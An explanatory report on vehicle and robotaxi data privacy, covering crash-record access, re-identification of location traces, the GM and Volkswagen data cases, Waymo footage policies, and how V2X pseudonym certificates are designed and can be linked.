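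This requires the vehicle to keep data long enough for someone to complain. Compressed video and a summary of the software's decisions might take 10 megabits a second, or 4.5 gigabytes an hour. A robotaxi that drives 20 hours a day would record 2.7 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on an ordinary disk. The key holders could then release only the minute or so around the collision.

For robotaxis, encrypted storage with shared keys probably offers the best balance after a collision. It is less suitable for near-misses, which happen too often for each record to be unlocked separately. The operator could instead remove passengers' details and report near-misses to a safety investigator under a rule like Germany's.

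### When the record counts against the driver

People who own cars with automated functions also worry that data from their own vehicle may be used to convict them. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. That finding helps Tesla and may harm the driver. It is more convincing from the NTSB than it would be from Tesla, which could release data faster when a driver is to blame than when its software is.

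The right not to incriminate oneself does little to keep crash records from the police. In the US, it stops the government from forcing people to testify against themselves, but a car creates its record automatically, before any questioning. European human rights law similarly does not usually extend the right to evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents that police seize with a warrant. Limits on searches protect drivers more. In *Mobley v. State* (2019), Georgia's Supreme Court ruled that police should have obtained a warrant before downloading crash data from a driver's car.

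A law could go further and allow crash data in civil claims but not in prosecutions. Drivers might then accept better recorders and have less reason to disable them. But a driver who killed someone at twice the speed limit could keep the best evidence out of criminal court, which would be hard to justify to the victim's family. A reasonable compromise would require a warrant in every criminal case and allow the data only for serious offences, so police could not use a minor collision to search the record for old speeding offences.

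The record can also clear a driver. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driver's seat is generally not guilty of an offence that results from how the car drives itself. To rely on this, they may need the driving-mode record to prove the system was on. A driver who cannot obtain that record would have to depend on the company that could be blamed instead.

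## How vehicle data exposes drivers, passengers and bystanders

The trip data that helps road authorities covers people's daily travel, while a crash record covers only a few seconds of driving. Companies often remove names before sharing trip data, but this does not make it anonymous, because the places where a car regularly stops usually identify one household, and often one person.

### From regular stops to a name

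Even if a company replaces each owner's name with a random number that stays the same for two weeks, the last place the car stops each day is probably the owner's home. Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tested this on 172 drivers who kept GPS receivers in their cars. Software estimated each driver's home as the median position of their last destinations before 3 a.m. each day. Half of the estimates were within about 61 metres of the right address.

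Krumm then searched an online phone directory for the person listed nearest to each estimated position. The best methods correctly named nine of the 172 drivers, or about 5%. Much of the problem was the directory, which listed 33% of the drivers at their own address. In addition, 13% of the drivers lived in buildings with several homes, where a parked car does not show which flat its driver lives in. Someone with better records of who lives where would probably name more people, so the 5% figure may well understate the risk today.

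A workplace is usually the next easiest to find, because a commuter's car is parked there for much of the day. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge counted how many American workers share the same combination of home and work areas. They used data on 103 million workers that the Census Bureau generates to resemble its real records without exposing anyone.

| Area known for both home and work | Workers who share the pair (median) | Workers who share it, for the most exposed tenth |
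|---|---|---|
| Census block, often a single city block | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract, similar in population to a US postcode area | 21 | 3 or fewer |
| County | 34,980 | 446 or fewer |

Most workers share their combination of home and work census blocks with no one else. Rounding positions to about a kilometre gives only moderate protection, since it still reveals the census tracts where a person lives and works.

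To identify someone from their home and workplace locations, an attacker needs a list that connects people with places, such as property records and a company's staff directory. A colleague who knows roughly where the person lives could identify them without one.

### How few points single out a car

Someone can also pick a person out of anonymised data without working out where that person lives. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. It found that four points, each giving only the hour and the area around a phone antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them.

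Four points, each a place and a time, can be enough to single out one person among 1.5 million because each point rules out most other people. If each point fits one person in 100, and the points are independent, all four fit only one person in 100 million, so a second match among 1.5 million people would be very unlikely. Neighbours often go to the same places at the same times, so real points are not fully independent, and people are somewhat less distinctive than this calculation suggests.

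Later tests on vehicles gave similar results. *Re-identification of Vehicular Location-Based Metadata* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) divided two Chinese cities into squares two kilometres wide and the day into 20-minute periods. Four points from one day singled out 95% of taxis in Shenzhen and 97% in Shanghai. Points close together in time singled out fewer taxis, because cars on the same road move together for a while.

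Taxis travel all over a city, so they may be easier to single out than private cars. *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* (Gao, Sun and Cai, 2019) covers a broader sample, the 14 million vehicles that number-plate cameras in Guangzhou recorded in one month. Five camera records of a vehicle were enough to single it out in about 90% of cases, even when the time of each record was known only to the nearest half-day.

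Many people can be identifiable even in very large location datasets, although some researchers have argued that such datasets hide people in the crowd. One estimate was that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the argument with phone records from a million people. The share of people singled out fell slowly as they added people, and they estimated with a model that it would be 93% in a population of 60 million. Using fewer assumptions, they also calculated a lower bound of 22%, or about 13 million people, so the true figure could be well below 93%.

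A company can go further and give every trip a new number, so that no identifier links one trip to the next. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tried to reconnect such trips. Their software treated places where trips began in the morning or ended in the evening as likely homes, and grouped trips that shared one. It then merged groups that shared rarely visited places, such as a partner's flat.

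The researchers assumed that an attacker knew four random points from a person's trips. In data from 74 people in Berlin, the attack recovered 86% of the trips made by the most exposed quarter of people, or about 18 out of 21 trips per person. Of the trips it assigned to them, 4% belonged to someone else. In Beijing, it recovered 66% of trips, and 23% of those it assigned were wrong. The attack skips possible homes where several trips start at about the same time, so it would probably work less well on dense data from a whole city.

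Fitness apps often hide the first and last few hundred metres of each trip to conceal where people live. When Ströbl and Kapp cut 100 to 300 metres from both ends, the attack became less accurate in Berlin but slightly more accurate in Beijing, so this protection is unreliable. It removes little from the middle of the journey, where a road authority would measure delay at junctions.

A unique record still has no name attached, and attackers have often identified fewer people than the uniqueness figures suggest. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a comparison of seven leading methods in which the best identified only about 20% of people. The gap arises because in uniqueness tests the attacker starts with correct points from the same dataset, while a real attacker has to find those points elsewhere, and they may be wrong or missing.

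An automated attempt to name everyone in a leaked dataset would probably fail to identify most people. The risk of being identified is much greater for someone whose former partner, employer or local newspaper already knows a few places they have been. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how people traced celebrities in published New York taxi records using paparazzi photographs, many of which showed the cab's identification number.

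### Routes from speed and pedal position

Removing satellite positions from vehicle data does not necessarily hide a car's route. A car's components exchange data such as speed and pedal position over an internal network called the Controller Area Network (CAN). In *CAN-Trace Attack*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) used just those two signals to recover routes in Sydney.

The researchers connected a laptop to the diagnostic ports of three cars and recorded both signals every tenth of a second. The software registered a stop when the speed was zero, and assumed the car was turning at a junction when the driver kept their foot off the accelerator for long enough. It multiplied speed by time to calculate the distance between these events, then searched a street map for a chain of roads with the same series of lengths.

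A made-up example shows how quickly the search narrows. Suppose the area has 40,000 stretches of road, counting each direction separately, and one in 20 roughly matches any given distance. The first distance leaves 2,000 candidates. If each junction offers three ways onward, the second distance leaves 2,000 × 3 ÷ 20 = 300. The third leaves 45, the fourth about seven and the fifth only one.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 279 drives, measuring how many junctions on the real route the software found in search areas of different sizes. In a square five kilometres wide, its ten best guesses together included an average of 91% of the junctions on urban routes and 99% on suburban ones. These figures overstate what an attacker could learn, because the attacker would not know which of the ten guesses was right. In a 30-kilometre square, which covers most of metropolitan Sydney, the software's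 single best guess included 50% of urban junctions and 37% of suburban ones.

The routes were also short, with five to 15 junctions about 100 metres apart. Longer routes were easier to recover. In urban areas, the best guess got 37% of the junctions right on routes with five junctions and 87% on routes with 15. An ordinary commute should therefore provide plenty of data to match, although the researchers did not test routes that long.

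Manufacturers and some apps may already receive these signals, so an attacker doesn't always need a laptop in the car. Some insurance programmes record how people drive but not where. If the records contain detailed speeds for whole trips, anyone who knows the driver's home town could try to reconstruct the routes, even though the driver may reasonably think their movements are private. A count of hard stops alone would not allow this.

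### Bystanders

Robotaxis affect the privacy of people who have never used one. According to Gizmodo, each Waymo vehicle has 29 external cameras that together cover every direction. The vehicle needs them to drive safely, but they also record pedestrians, other drivers and people at their front doors.

Waymo's help page *Cameras inside the car* states that the company did not design its systems to use this data to identify individuals. This describes what the driving software does, but it does not prevent someone from later identifying a face or number plate in a saved video. Waymo's current privacy policy (Waymo, 2026) says customers can review and edit information through their accounts, but a pedestrian has no account and may not know that a particular car recorded them.

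The more often a fleet's vehicles pass a place, the more they record there. Suppose robotaxis pass a house 40 times a day at random times, and their cameras film the front door for ten seconds each time. A visitor who takes ten seconds to go inside has about a 1% chance of being recorded. With 1,000 passes a day, the chance is about 20%. A small fleet therefore records very little of most people's lives, but a large one on a busy street could become a fairly effective surveillance network if its operator kept the video.

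### Passengers

Passengers have more choice than bystanders but reveal more. Most Waymo riders must connect a Google account, which gives the company their name, email address and profile picture, according to an earlier version of Waymo's policy. The company can therefore link a cabin recording to the person who booked the ride. It may know less about that person's friends in the car, who never accepted its terms.

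In July 2026 police in San Mateo, California, took two 15-year-olds from a Waymo robotaxi. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that the teenagers were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car. Police said that Waymo's systems detected the behaviour and that the company then disabled the vehicle and contacted them. According to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026), the car then waited in a parking lot until officers arrived.

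Waymo had good reasons to act. Someone outside the car could have mistaken a toy gun for a real one, and a taxi driver might also have called the police. But a driver normally remembers only part of a journey, while a camera can record all of it. The police joked on Facebook: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" Passengers also cannot easily judge what a remote company will treat as an emergency.

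### Police requests for footage

Waymo is much more cautious about sharing footage when the police ask first. In November 2026, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company considers only formal legal requests, such as search warrants and court orders, and reviews the scope of each one (EconoTimes, *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*).

Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo vehicles in the Phoenix area go unsolved, and that police have repeatedly requested video that never arrived. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026) reports that a thief used a Waymo as a getaway car and police got nothing from it.

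These cases show a real drawback of requiring warrants, because the missing video might have identified the drivers, but they are not a strong argument against the requirement. A request for two minutes of video from a robotaxi that another car has just hit is narrow and easy to justify, so a judge could approve it quickly. The requirement matters more when police want video from every robotaxi that passed a protest or a clinic. Waymo could reasonably save the relevant video as soon as officers ask, then release it when the warrant arrives.

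Waymo's policy does not fully protect passengers because it covers only requests from the police. The company can still contact the police on its own initiative, as it did in San Mateo. US constitutional limits on searches apply mainly to the government and generally don't stop a company from volunteering a recording. Gizmodo reports that Waymo does not disclose how often it shares footage or in what circumstances, so outsiders cannot check how it applies the policy. Publishing regular totals of requests, refusals and voluntary disclosures would help them do so without identifying anyone.

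### How General Motors' driving data reached insurers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that General Motors (GM) used a misleading enrolment process to sign people up for its OnStar connected services and for Smart Driver, an OnStar feature. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that, according to the FTC, consumers often did not understand that they had joined a data-collection programme.

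GM used its Smart Driver program to collect precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles. The FTC alleged that GM then sold this data to third parties without the drivers' consent. Some of it went to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for companies such as lenders and insurers. An insurer could use such a file to set a driver's premium. Rallies' *FTC Bars GM OnStar From Sharing Geolocation Data, Mandates Consent Process* names LexisNexis and Verisk as two of the buyers and credits a New York Times investigation with revealing the sales in 2024.

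Insurers have a legitimate reason to want driving data. People who drive safely could pay less, and a price based on how someone drives may be fairer than one based on their age or postcode. But drivers can benefit from the choice to share their data only if they know they have it. The data can also be misleading, because a record of hard braking does not show whether the driver was careless or stopped for a child in the road.

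The FTC announced its case against GM in January 2025 and received public comments on a proposed settlement. It finalised the order without changes on 14 January 2026 (Parker Poe, *FTC Finalizes Order Alleging Improper Collection and Sale of Geolocation Data*, 2026). GM may not disclose location or driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, with some exceptions, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their connected vehicles. It must also let American consumers request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion, and let drivers turn off the collection of precise locations if their car has the necessary technology.

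GM settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order also lets GM sell data to reporting agencies again after five years if drivers agree. Its protection will then depend largely on how clearly GM asks for consent. GM's cars also provided the data that improved traffic signals in Birmingham and Pontiac, so a complete ban on sharing would have blocked beneficial uses too. Insurers needed to know who the drivers were, but traffic engineers did not.

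### How Volkswagen exposed the locations of electric cars

Vehicle data can be exposed without being sold. A leak at the Volkswagen group exposed data that its software subsidiary, Cariad, had collected from about 800,000 electric cars made by Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda. Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* reports that the leak affected only cars whose drivers had connected them and signed up for online services. Złotowski (2025), in *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, lists location, battery level, and when the car was switched on and off among the leaked data.

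The German politician Nadja Weippert needed an app to control some functions of her Volkswagen ID.3 remotely. TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info* reports that the system had recorded her car's precise location every time she switched it off. An app that helps someone find a parked car needs only its latest position, whereas a list of every place the car has stopped reveals where its driver lives, works and sleeps. An attacker with that list would not have to separate the stops from the rest of the journey, as Krumm had to.

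For months, errors in the setup of two Cariad applications exposed several terabytes of data that the company had stored on Amazon's cloud service. A whistleblower told the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, which informed Cariad on 26 November 2024. Cariad then closed the security gap. The magazine Der Spiegel investigated the leak with the club and published the story in December. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that the investigators checked the records against data from politicians, including a member of the federal parliament.

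The exposed data included precise locations for about 460,000 cars. Reports put the accuracy at ten centimetres, but this is probably the precision of the stored coordinates, since ordinary satellite positions can be wrong by several metres, and either would be enough to find a driveway. According to Motor1, the data covered drivers at Ramstein, a US air base, and 35 electric cars belonging to the Hamburg police. Electrek (2024) repeats Der Spiegel's example of a car parked outside a brothel.

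Cariad blamed a misconfiguration and said it did not combine the data to build profiles of individuals. But someone else could have done so, because the movements could be linked to owners' contact details. Electrek reports no evidence that anyone other than the investigators accessed the data, though this does not prove that nobody did. Better security would have prevented this leak, and deleting old positions would have limited the harm from any leak.

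### Phones and number-plate cameras

People who worry about car data usually carry a phone, and many drive past cameras that read their number plates. To the extent that these systems already track them, data from the car adds less. A phone goes indoors with its owner, and its apps can record precise positions. A complete phone history would therefore often reveal more than a car's data, especially if several family members share the car.

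| Source | What it can show | How to avoid it | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone network records | The area around the nearest antenna | Leave the phone at home or switch it off | The exact building |
| Number-plate cameras | When a vehicle passed fixed points | Take a road without cameras | Where the vehicle stopped, and often who was inside |
| Vehicle telemetry | Precise stops or whole routes; speed and braking | Turn it off, if the car allows this | Who was driving |
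| Robotaxi recordings | Passengers, and people on the street | Passengers can travel another way; bystanders have little choice | Places with no robotaxi nearby |

The objection is weaker for stops and driving behaviour. Guangzhou's cameras produced 260 million records of 14 million vehicles in a month, or about 19 per vehicle on average. The Pontiac trajectories had a new record about every three seconds, so a car would produce 19 in less than a minute. Cameras can show that a car entered a neighbourhood, but the car's own data can also show which house it visited and how hard it braked on the way.

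Vehicle data also lets more people and organisations track someone's movements. A driver may trust a phone company but not a car maker, an insurer or a stranger who picks up the car's safety broadcasts. Cabin recordings capture conversations and behaviour that number-plate cameras would miss.

Existing tracking can make vehicle data more dangerous, because one dataset can identify people in another. For example, a named person's phone network records might show only the area around each antenna the phone used. Four of those approximate locations may be enough to find the same person's car in a dataset without names. The car's stops would then reveal exact addresses that the phone records did not.

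## Changing identifiers in vehicle broadcasts, and how vehicles are tracked anyway

A driver can leave a phone at home or decline an online service, but a car with a V2X radio announces its position to everyone within a few hundred metres. Every safety broadcast carries a digital signature, because otherwise anyone with a transmitter could fake a message from a car braking ahead. The sender creates the signature with a private key and supplies a certificate containing the matching public key, which receivers use to check the signature. If a car kept the same certificate for years, anyone with a receiver could use it to recognise the car, as they could with a number plate, but without having to see it.

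Engineers therefore give each car many pseudonym certificates and program it to switch between them. This works well against someone who hears the car once, but much less well against someone who listens at many junctions, because other information in the messages often links the car's old and new certificates.

### How a car gets its certificates

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that a partnership of carmakers developed with the U.S. Department of Transportation. An enrolment authority first checks that the car's radio is an approved model and gives it an enrolment certificate, which works like a passport. The car shows this certificate only to the credential system, never to other cars.

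To get pseudonym certificates, the car sends a request to a registration authority. The request passes through a proxy that replaces the car's network address with its own, so the registration authority does not learn where the car is. The registration authority checks the car's enrolment certificate and splits the request into one request per certificate. It then shuffles these with requests from other cars and passes them to a pseudonym authority, which makes the certificates. The trial version shuffled 10,000 requests at a time, or a day's worth if that was fewer. The pseudonym authority encrypts each certificate so that only the car can open it, and the registration authority bundles them by week for the car to download.

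The car would normally have to create and upload thousands of public keys for this. Instead it sends one, A = aG, where a is a secret number and G is an agreed point on an elliptic curve. It is easy to calculate A from a, but ordinary computers cannot do the reverse in any practical amount of time. The registration authority uses a formula f, which the car supplied, to make a different key for each certificate. The pseudonym authority then adds a random number cᵢ to each:

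public key i = A + f(i)G + cᵢG

private key i = a + f(i) + cᵢ

The registration authority never sees cᵢ, so it cannot recognise the finished key in a broadcast. The pseudonym authority knows the finished key but not which car requested it. Only the car holds the secret value a, so only the car can sign. A large enough quantum computer could work out a, and engineers would then have to redesign this step.

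At full scale the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles, or about 19 a week for each vehicle. This is close to the minimum of 20 that Brecht and colleagues recommend. The largest comparable system they know of issues fewer than 10 billion a year, for payment cards. The US needs far fewer than 300 billion because NHTSA withdrew its plan to put a radio in every new car.

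An earlier trial gave every certificate its own five-minute slot. Each car therefore needed 105,120 certificates a year, and more than 95% went unused because cars are parked most of the day. In the newer design, a car has 20 certificates that are all valid for the whole week, and it might use one for five minutes before switching to another. This saves a lot of storage, but 20 certificates cover only 100 minutes of driving before the car has to reuse them. A car driven for an hour a day has 84 five-minute periods a week, so it uses each certificate about four times.

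Someone who listens over several days can use the repeated certificates to recognise a car. If a car leaves home and returns every day, using a randomly chosen certificate each time, a receiver on the driver's street would pick up about ten of the 20 certificates in a week. If a second receiver, outside a clinic, picks up the car once that week, there is about a 51% chance that the certificate is one of those ten. The certificates are all replaced the following week, so the old ones no longer help, but the receiver on the driver's street can start collecting the new ones.

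### What each organisation knows

| Organisation | What it knows | What it cannot find out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The car's network address | What the car asked for |
| Registration authority | Which enrolled device asked for certificates | Which certificates the device received |
| Pseudonym authority | Every certificate it made | Which device has it, and which certificates belong together |
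| Each of two linkage authorities | A series of numbers for each device | Which device that is, and what its certificates look like |
| Misbehaviour authority | Suspicious messages that cars report | Whether two certificates belong to the same device |

An employee of the registration authority who wanted to follow a neighbour's car would know that it had received certificates, but would not recognise them in a broadcast. An employee of the pseudonym authority would recognise the certificates but not know whose they were. If the two compared records, they could list every certificate the neighbour's car has. Brecht and colleagues therefore require separate organisations to run the two authorities.

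The pseudonym authority and the two linkage authorities are kept separate from one another because any two of them, by pooling their data, could work out which certificates belong to the same device. The data wouldn't show whose device it is, but someone who had it could match the certificates to a car by seeing the car once while receiving its broadcasts.

At least two organisations must therefore cooperate to track a car through its certificates. This protects people well against one dishonest employee or one stolen database, but less well against a government with legal power over all the organisations.

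### Reporting and revoking a bad device

A valid certificate does not stop a faulty or hacked radio from sending false positions. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports a position three metres to the left of its real one, which could trigger collision warnings in oncoming cars. A risk assessment for the project found that the main danger was drivers switching the system off after too many false alarms. But the assessment assumed that messages would only produce warnings, and a false message could do more harm to an autonomous vehicle that brakes in response.

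A car that detects something suspicious saves the messages and sends them in an encrypted report to the misbehaviour authority. The report also contains the reporting car's certificate, which the misbehaviour authority could use to reconstruct the routes of people who report problems. To prevent this, the registration authority shuffles reports from many cars before forwarding them.

The misbehaviour authority then needs to know whether reports about different certificates concern the same device. To allow this, every certificate contains a linkage value, which combines one binary number from each of the two linkage authorities. The linkage value has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1010 and 0110 give 1100. Someone who knows only one of the numbers learns nothing about the linkage value.

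The misbehaviour authority asks the pseudonym authority for the encrypted numbers behind two certificates, then asks one linkage authority whether they belong to the same device. The linkage authority can answer with just a yes or no. Brecht and colleagues recommend regularly auditing the logs and limiting how many such questions the misbehaviour authority may ask.

If the device is bad, the misbehaviour authority revokes all its remaining certificates at once. Each linkage authority calculates its numbers from a seed that changes every week. In simplified form, the seed for week i is:

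sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function, like the one in a tamper-evident crash log, so anyone who knows this week's seed can calculate all the later ones but none of the earlier ones. The misbehaviour authority publishes the current seed from each linkage authority. Every other car uses these seeds to calculate the bad device's linkage values and ignores messages that contain them. The registration authority also refuses the device new certificates. Because the earlier seeds stay secret, publishing the current ones does not expose where the car went before its radio failed.

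A revoked device takes up about 40 bytes on the list. Listing three years of its certificates separately, at 8 bytes each, would take about 25,000 bytes. Even so, the designers guarantee only that each car can store 10,000 entries. If 1% of 300 million vehicles had bad radios, the list would have 3 million entries, and many cars would have to ignore most of it. Brecht and colleagues suggested giving priority to nearby or dangerous devices but had not settled how to do so.

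### American and European rules for changing certificates

*Pre-standardization study on pseudonym change management* (2025), published by the European telecoms standards body ETSI, sets out the main rules for when a car should change its pseudonym. In the table below, the US column gives SAE International's recommendation and the European column gives European Commission policy.

| Stage of the trip | United States | Europe |
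|---|---|---|
| Start | New certificate when the car starts | New certificate if the ignition was off for at least 10 minutes and the car is moving |
| Early in the trip | Every 5 minutes | After 800 to 1,500 metres, then after at least another 800 metres plus 2 to 6 minutes |
| Long trips | Every 5 minutes | After another 10 to 20 km, then every 25 to 35 km |

The European rule is meant to split at least 95% of trips into three parts that nobody can link: one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end. A listener who knows where someone lives could not then tell where that person went. The minimum of 800 metres is based on an assumed radio range of 400 metres and is meant to prevent one receiver from picking up two changes in a row.

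Changing the certificate doesn't prevent tracking if other data in the message links the new certificate to the old one. The car must therefore change its station number and network addresses at the same moment, and clear its path history, a list of recent positions that broadcasts can include.

The European rule seems to suit private cars better than robotaxis. A robotaxi may work all day without switching off for 10 minutes, so after its first few changes it would keep each certificate for 25 to 35 km. That is long enough to cover two or three complete passenger trips, including their start and end addresses. An operator could fix this by changing the certificate during every trip, some distance from the pick-up and the drop-off.

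### The Luxembourg simulation

*How well can your car be tracked* (Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the European rule on a simulated day of traffic in Luxembourg City, with 214,315 vehicles, realistic roads and traffic lights, and an average trip of 8.6 km. About 81% of trips were long enough to split into three parts, short of the 95% target.

The researchers placed imaginary receivers at 50, 100 or 200 junctions, each with a range of 100 metres. With 200 junctions, the receivers covered at most 4% of the city's area, but 96% of the vehicles passed within range of at least one. With 50 junctions, 79% did.

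The tracking software first measured how long cars that kept the same certificate usually took to drive between two junctions, and how many cars made the trip. When a certificate disappeared at one junction and a new one appeared at another, the software used these statistics to infer whether both belonged to the same car. The researchers then repeated the test with each vehicle's length and width, which the broadcasts include.

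| Information used | Measure | 50 junctions | 100 junctions | 200 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Share of the software's links that were correct | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Position and time | Share of all true links that it found | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| Position, time and vehicle size | Share of the software's links that were correct | 51% | 59% | 71% |
| Position, time and vehicle size | Share of all true links that it found | 74% | 72% | 76% |

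Without vehicle size, the software was wrong nearly nine times out of ten, even with 200 receivers. Varied routes and unpredictable waits at traffic lights gave drivers a good deal of protection, but the two size measurements in each message removed most of it. The researchers took sizes, to the nearest 10 cm, from Luxembourg's register of about 322,000 cars. Only 99 cars had a size that no other car shared, but to be tracked, a car only has to differ in size from the few others that could have reached the next junction at that moment.

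Escher and colleagues also report that the software followed more than 80% of observed vehicles through their entire journey. They measured each journey from the first junction where a receiver detected the car to the last, which may leave out the home and the destination. With 200 receivers, 41% of the vehicles never changed certificates between receivers, so the software could follow them without guessing. It followed about 71% of the rest correctly, according to the study's counts. This is still high enough to make the rule a weak defence against a city-wide network.

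The results could understate how easily cars can be tracked in the next few years. Every simulated car had a radio, and the software made more mistakes in heavier traffic because more cars of the same size were nearby. If only 4% of cars transmit, a car that changes its certificate will often be the only possible match. People who buy equipped cars early would have the least protection.

Few individuals could install receivers at 200 junctions, but some road authorities, such as Georgia's, already have more than that. A road authority that saved every broadcast could run this kind of analysis without buying new equipment.

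The most obvious remedy is to send less precise sizes. The European standard already has codes for marking length and width as unavailable (Zolotavkin, Baryshev and colleagues, 2023, *Improving unlinkability in C-ITS*). But a receiver that does not know whether a lorry or a small car is approaching cannot predict a collision as accurately. A compromise would be to round sizes up to a few broad classes. Other cars would then treat the vehicle as slightly bigger than it is, which might cause some unnecessary warnings but should not hide a real danger. Escher and colleagues tested only messages with exact sizes and messages with no sizes, so it is unclear how broad the classes would have to be.

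### Wi-Fi signals that join the gaps

A car's other radios can also reveal that two certificates belong to it. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Valgimigli and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, simulated 500 vehicles over 20 minutes in Modena, Italy, with receivers at three junctions, each with a range of 50 metres. An existing method could follow cars that changed certificates within a receiver's range, but usually lost those that changed them between receivers' ranges.

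The researchers therefore also listened for each car's Wi-Fi hotspot. The hotspot kept the same identifier when the V2X certificate changed, so they could use it to link the certificates a car used at different junctions. The method worked against all five of the certificate-changing rules in the main test. It did better than an older tracking method in every scenario where the two were compared, and its best score was about twice as high. Turning off the V2X radio during a certificate change made little difference, because the Wi-Fi kept transmitting.

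This was a small simulation, and the method depends on cars having an active hotspot with a fixed identifier. Someone who can follow that identifier can tell that the same car passed both junctions, even without V2X. The safety broadcast adds the car's exact lane, speed and path at each junction.

Manufacturers could change the Wi-Fi identifier together with the certificate, or switch off the hotspot when nobody is using it. They would also have to deal with the network's name, which the owner may have chosen and which might include the owner's own name. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues say that Bluetooth and tyre-pressure sensors could also be used to track vehicles, so a V2X standard alone cannot solve the problem.

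### Why nearby cars must be able to follow each other

Some engineers think it is a mistake even to try to hide a car from people close to it. Eckhoff and Sommer argue in *Readjusting the Privacy Goals in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* that any method that confuses a roadside eavesdropper is likely to confuse other cars too. To avoid a collision, a car has to work out where each nearby vehicle is going, so it must know which messages come from the same vehicle. The eavesdropper receives the same messages and wants to link them in the same way.

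Eckhoff and Sommer tested this by giving simulated cars near four junctions better protection than any real system would. Each car used a new certificate for every message, and the tracking software received only position, speed and direction, with errors of about four metres added to the positions. At one or two messages a second, fewer than 5% of cars escaped tracking. With recorded movements from a Los Angeles motorway, no car escaped unless messages were more than a second apart. Cars became hard to follow when they sent only one message every five seconds, which is far too slow for collision warnings.

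This is strong evidence that changing identifiers does not stop a receiver from tracking a car if it picks up the car's broadcasts continuously. The simulated tracker did not even use vehicle size, and real safety broadcasts can arrive ten times a second.

Eckhoff and Sommer add that a nearby person could follow the car. The comparison seems fair for a single car, but it understates what radio makes possible, because a receiver can also record every other passing car at almost no extra cost. Eckhoff and Sommer partly accept this, and want certificate changes to protect people wherever the eavesdropper has no receiver.

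That protection depends on the length of the gap. In a simulated motorway with 800 metres between the areas covered by two receivers, five-minute certificates barely helped. A car at 30 m/s crosses the gap in 27 seconds, so only about 9% of cars would change certificates inside it. When certificates lasted 50 seconds, about 80% of cars changed in the gap in the heaviest traffic, and the software lost track of more than half of those. If a city had a receiver at every junction, few gaps would be long enough to help.

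Eckhoff and Sommer propose that all cars change certificates at the same moment, so that a tracker has more candidates to consider. For a short time afterwards, each car would include its old identifier in its messages so that nearby cars could match it to the new one. An eavesdropper within range could match them too, but could probably have worked out the match anyway.

In their design only one certificate is valid at a time, so a hacked car can't use 20 certificates at once to pretend to be 20 cars, for example to fake a traffic jam. But with ten-minute slots, a car has to store 1,008 certificates for each week instead of 20, and Brecht and colleagues rejected a similar arrangement because secure memory in cars was too expensive. The improvement in privacy may also be small. With a two-kilometre gap and certificates lasting 150 or 300 seconds, only about 4% to 12% of cars escaped tracking.

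### Silent periods and other ways to hide a change

A car is harder to follow if it stops transmitting for a few seconds when it changes certificates, especially if it turns or changes lanes while silent. SAE earlier recommended changing certificates every 120 seconds and then staying silent for a random 3 to 13 seconds. The European project PRESERVE simulated this with a collision-warning system for junctions and, according to ETSI, found that privacy was decent but safety fell drastically.

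A car that goes silent for an average of 8 seconds after every 120 seconds of transmission is silent about 6% of the time. When two such cars approach a junction, there is a 12% chance that at least one is silent at a given moment. At 15 m/s, a car travels 45 metres during the shortest silence and 195 metres during the longest. ETSI gives the example of a car that falls silent, overtakes a van and reappears beside another car that has just started to change lanes.

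Even when a car doesn't go silent, changing its certificate can make it look like two or more cars, because other cars keep the old identifier in memory for a while. ETSI calls the extra ones "ghost vehicles". Eckhoff and Sommer's announcements would prevent this by indicating which old entry receivers should delete.

Another option is to delay the change until the danger has passed. PRESERVE's researchers suggested that a car should not change certificates while approaching a junction. Both American and European standards let safety software block a change in an emergency. In the European standard, a block lasts up to 255 seconds, but software can keep renewing it, so a badly written or malicious app could make a car keep one certificate until it expires. ETSI recommends a limit of 15 minutes and suggests that only trusted safety software should be able to renew a block.

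Road authorities could also encrypt messages around a junction. A roadside unit would give passing cars a shared key, and a casual eavesdropper without the key could not read their positions. The cars could still read each other's messages, which avoids the main conflict with safety. But the road authority, which has the most receivers, could also read them, as could anyone who got the key by driving past in an equipped car.

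Zolotavkin and colleagues propose that pairs of cars tell each other their true positions and then broadcast slightly false ones. The cars choose the false positions, within an agreed limit, to make it as hard as possible for a listener to tell which car sent which message. The system may not tolerate much error if receivers need to know which lane a car is in.

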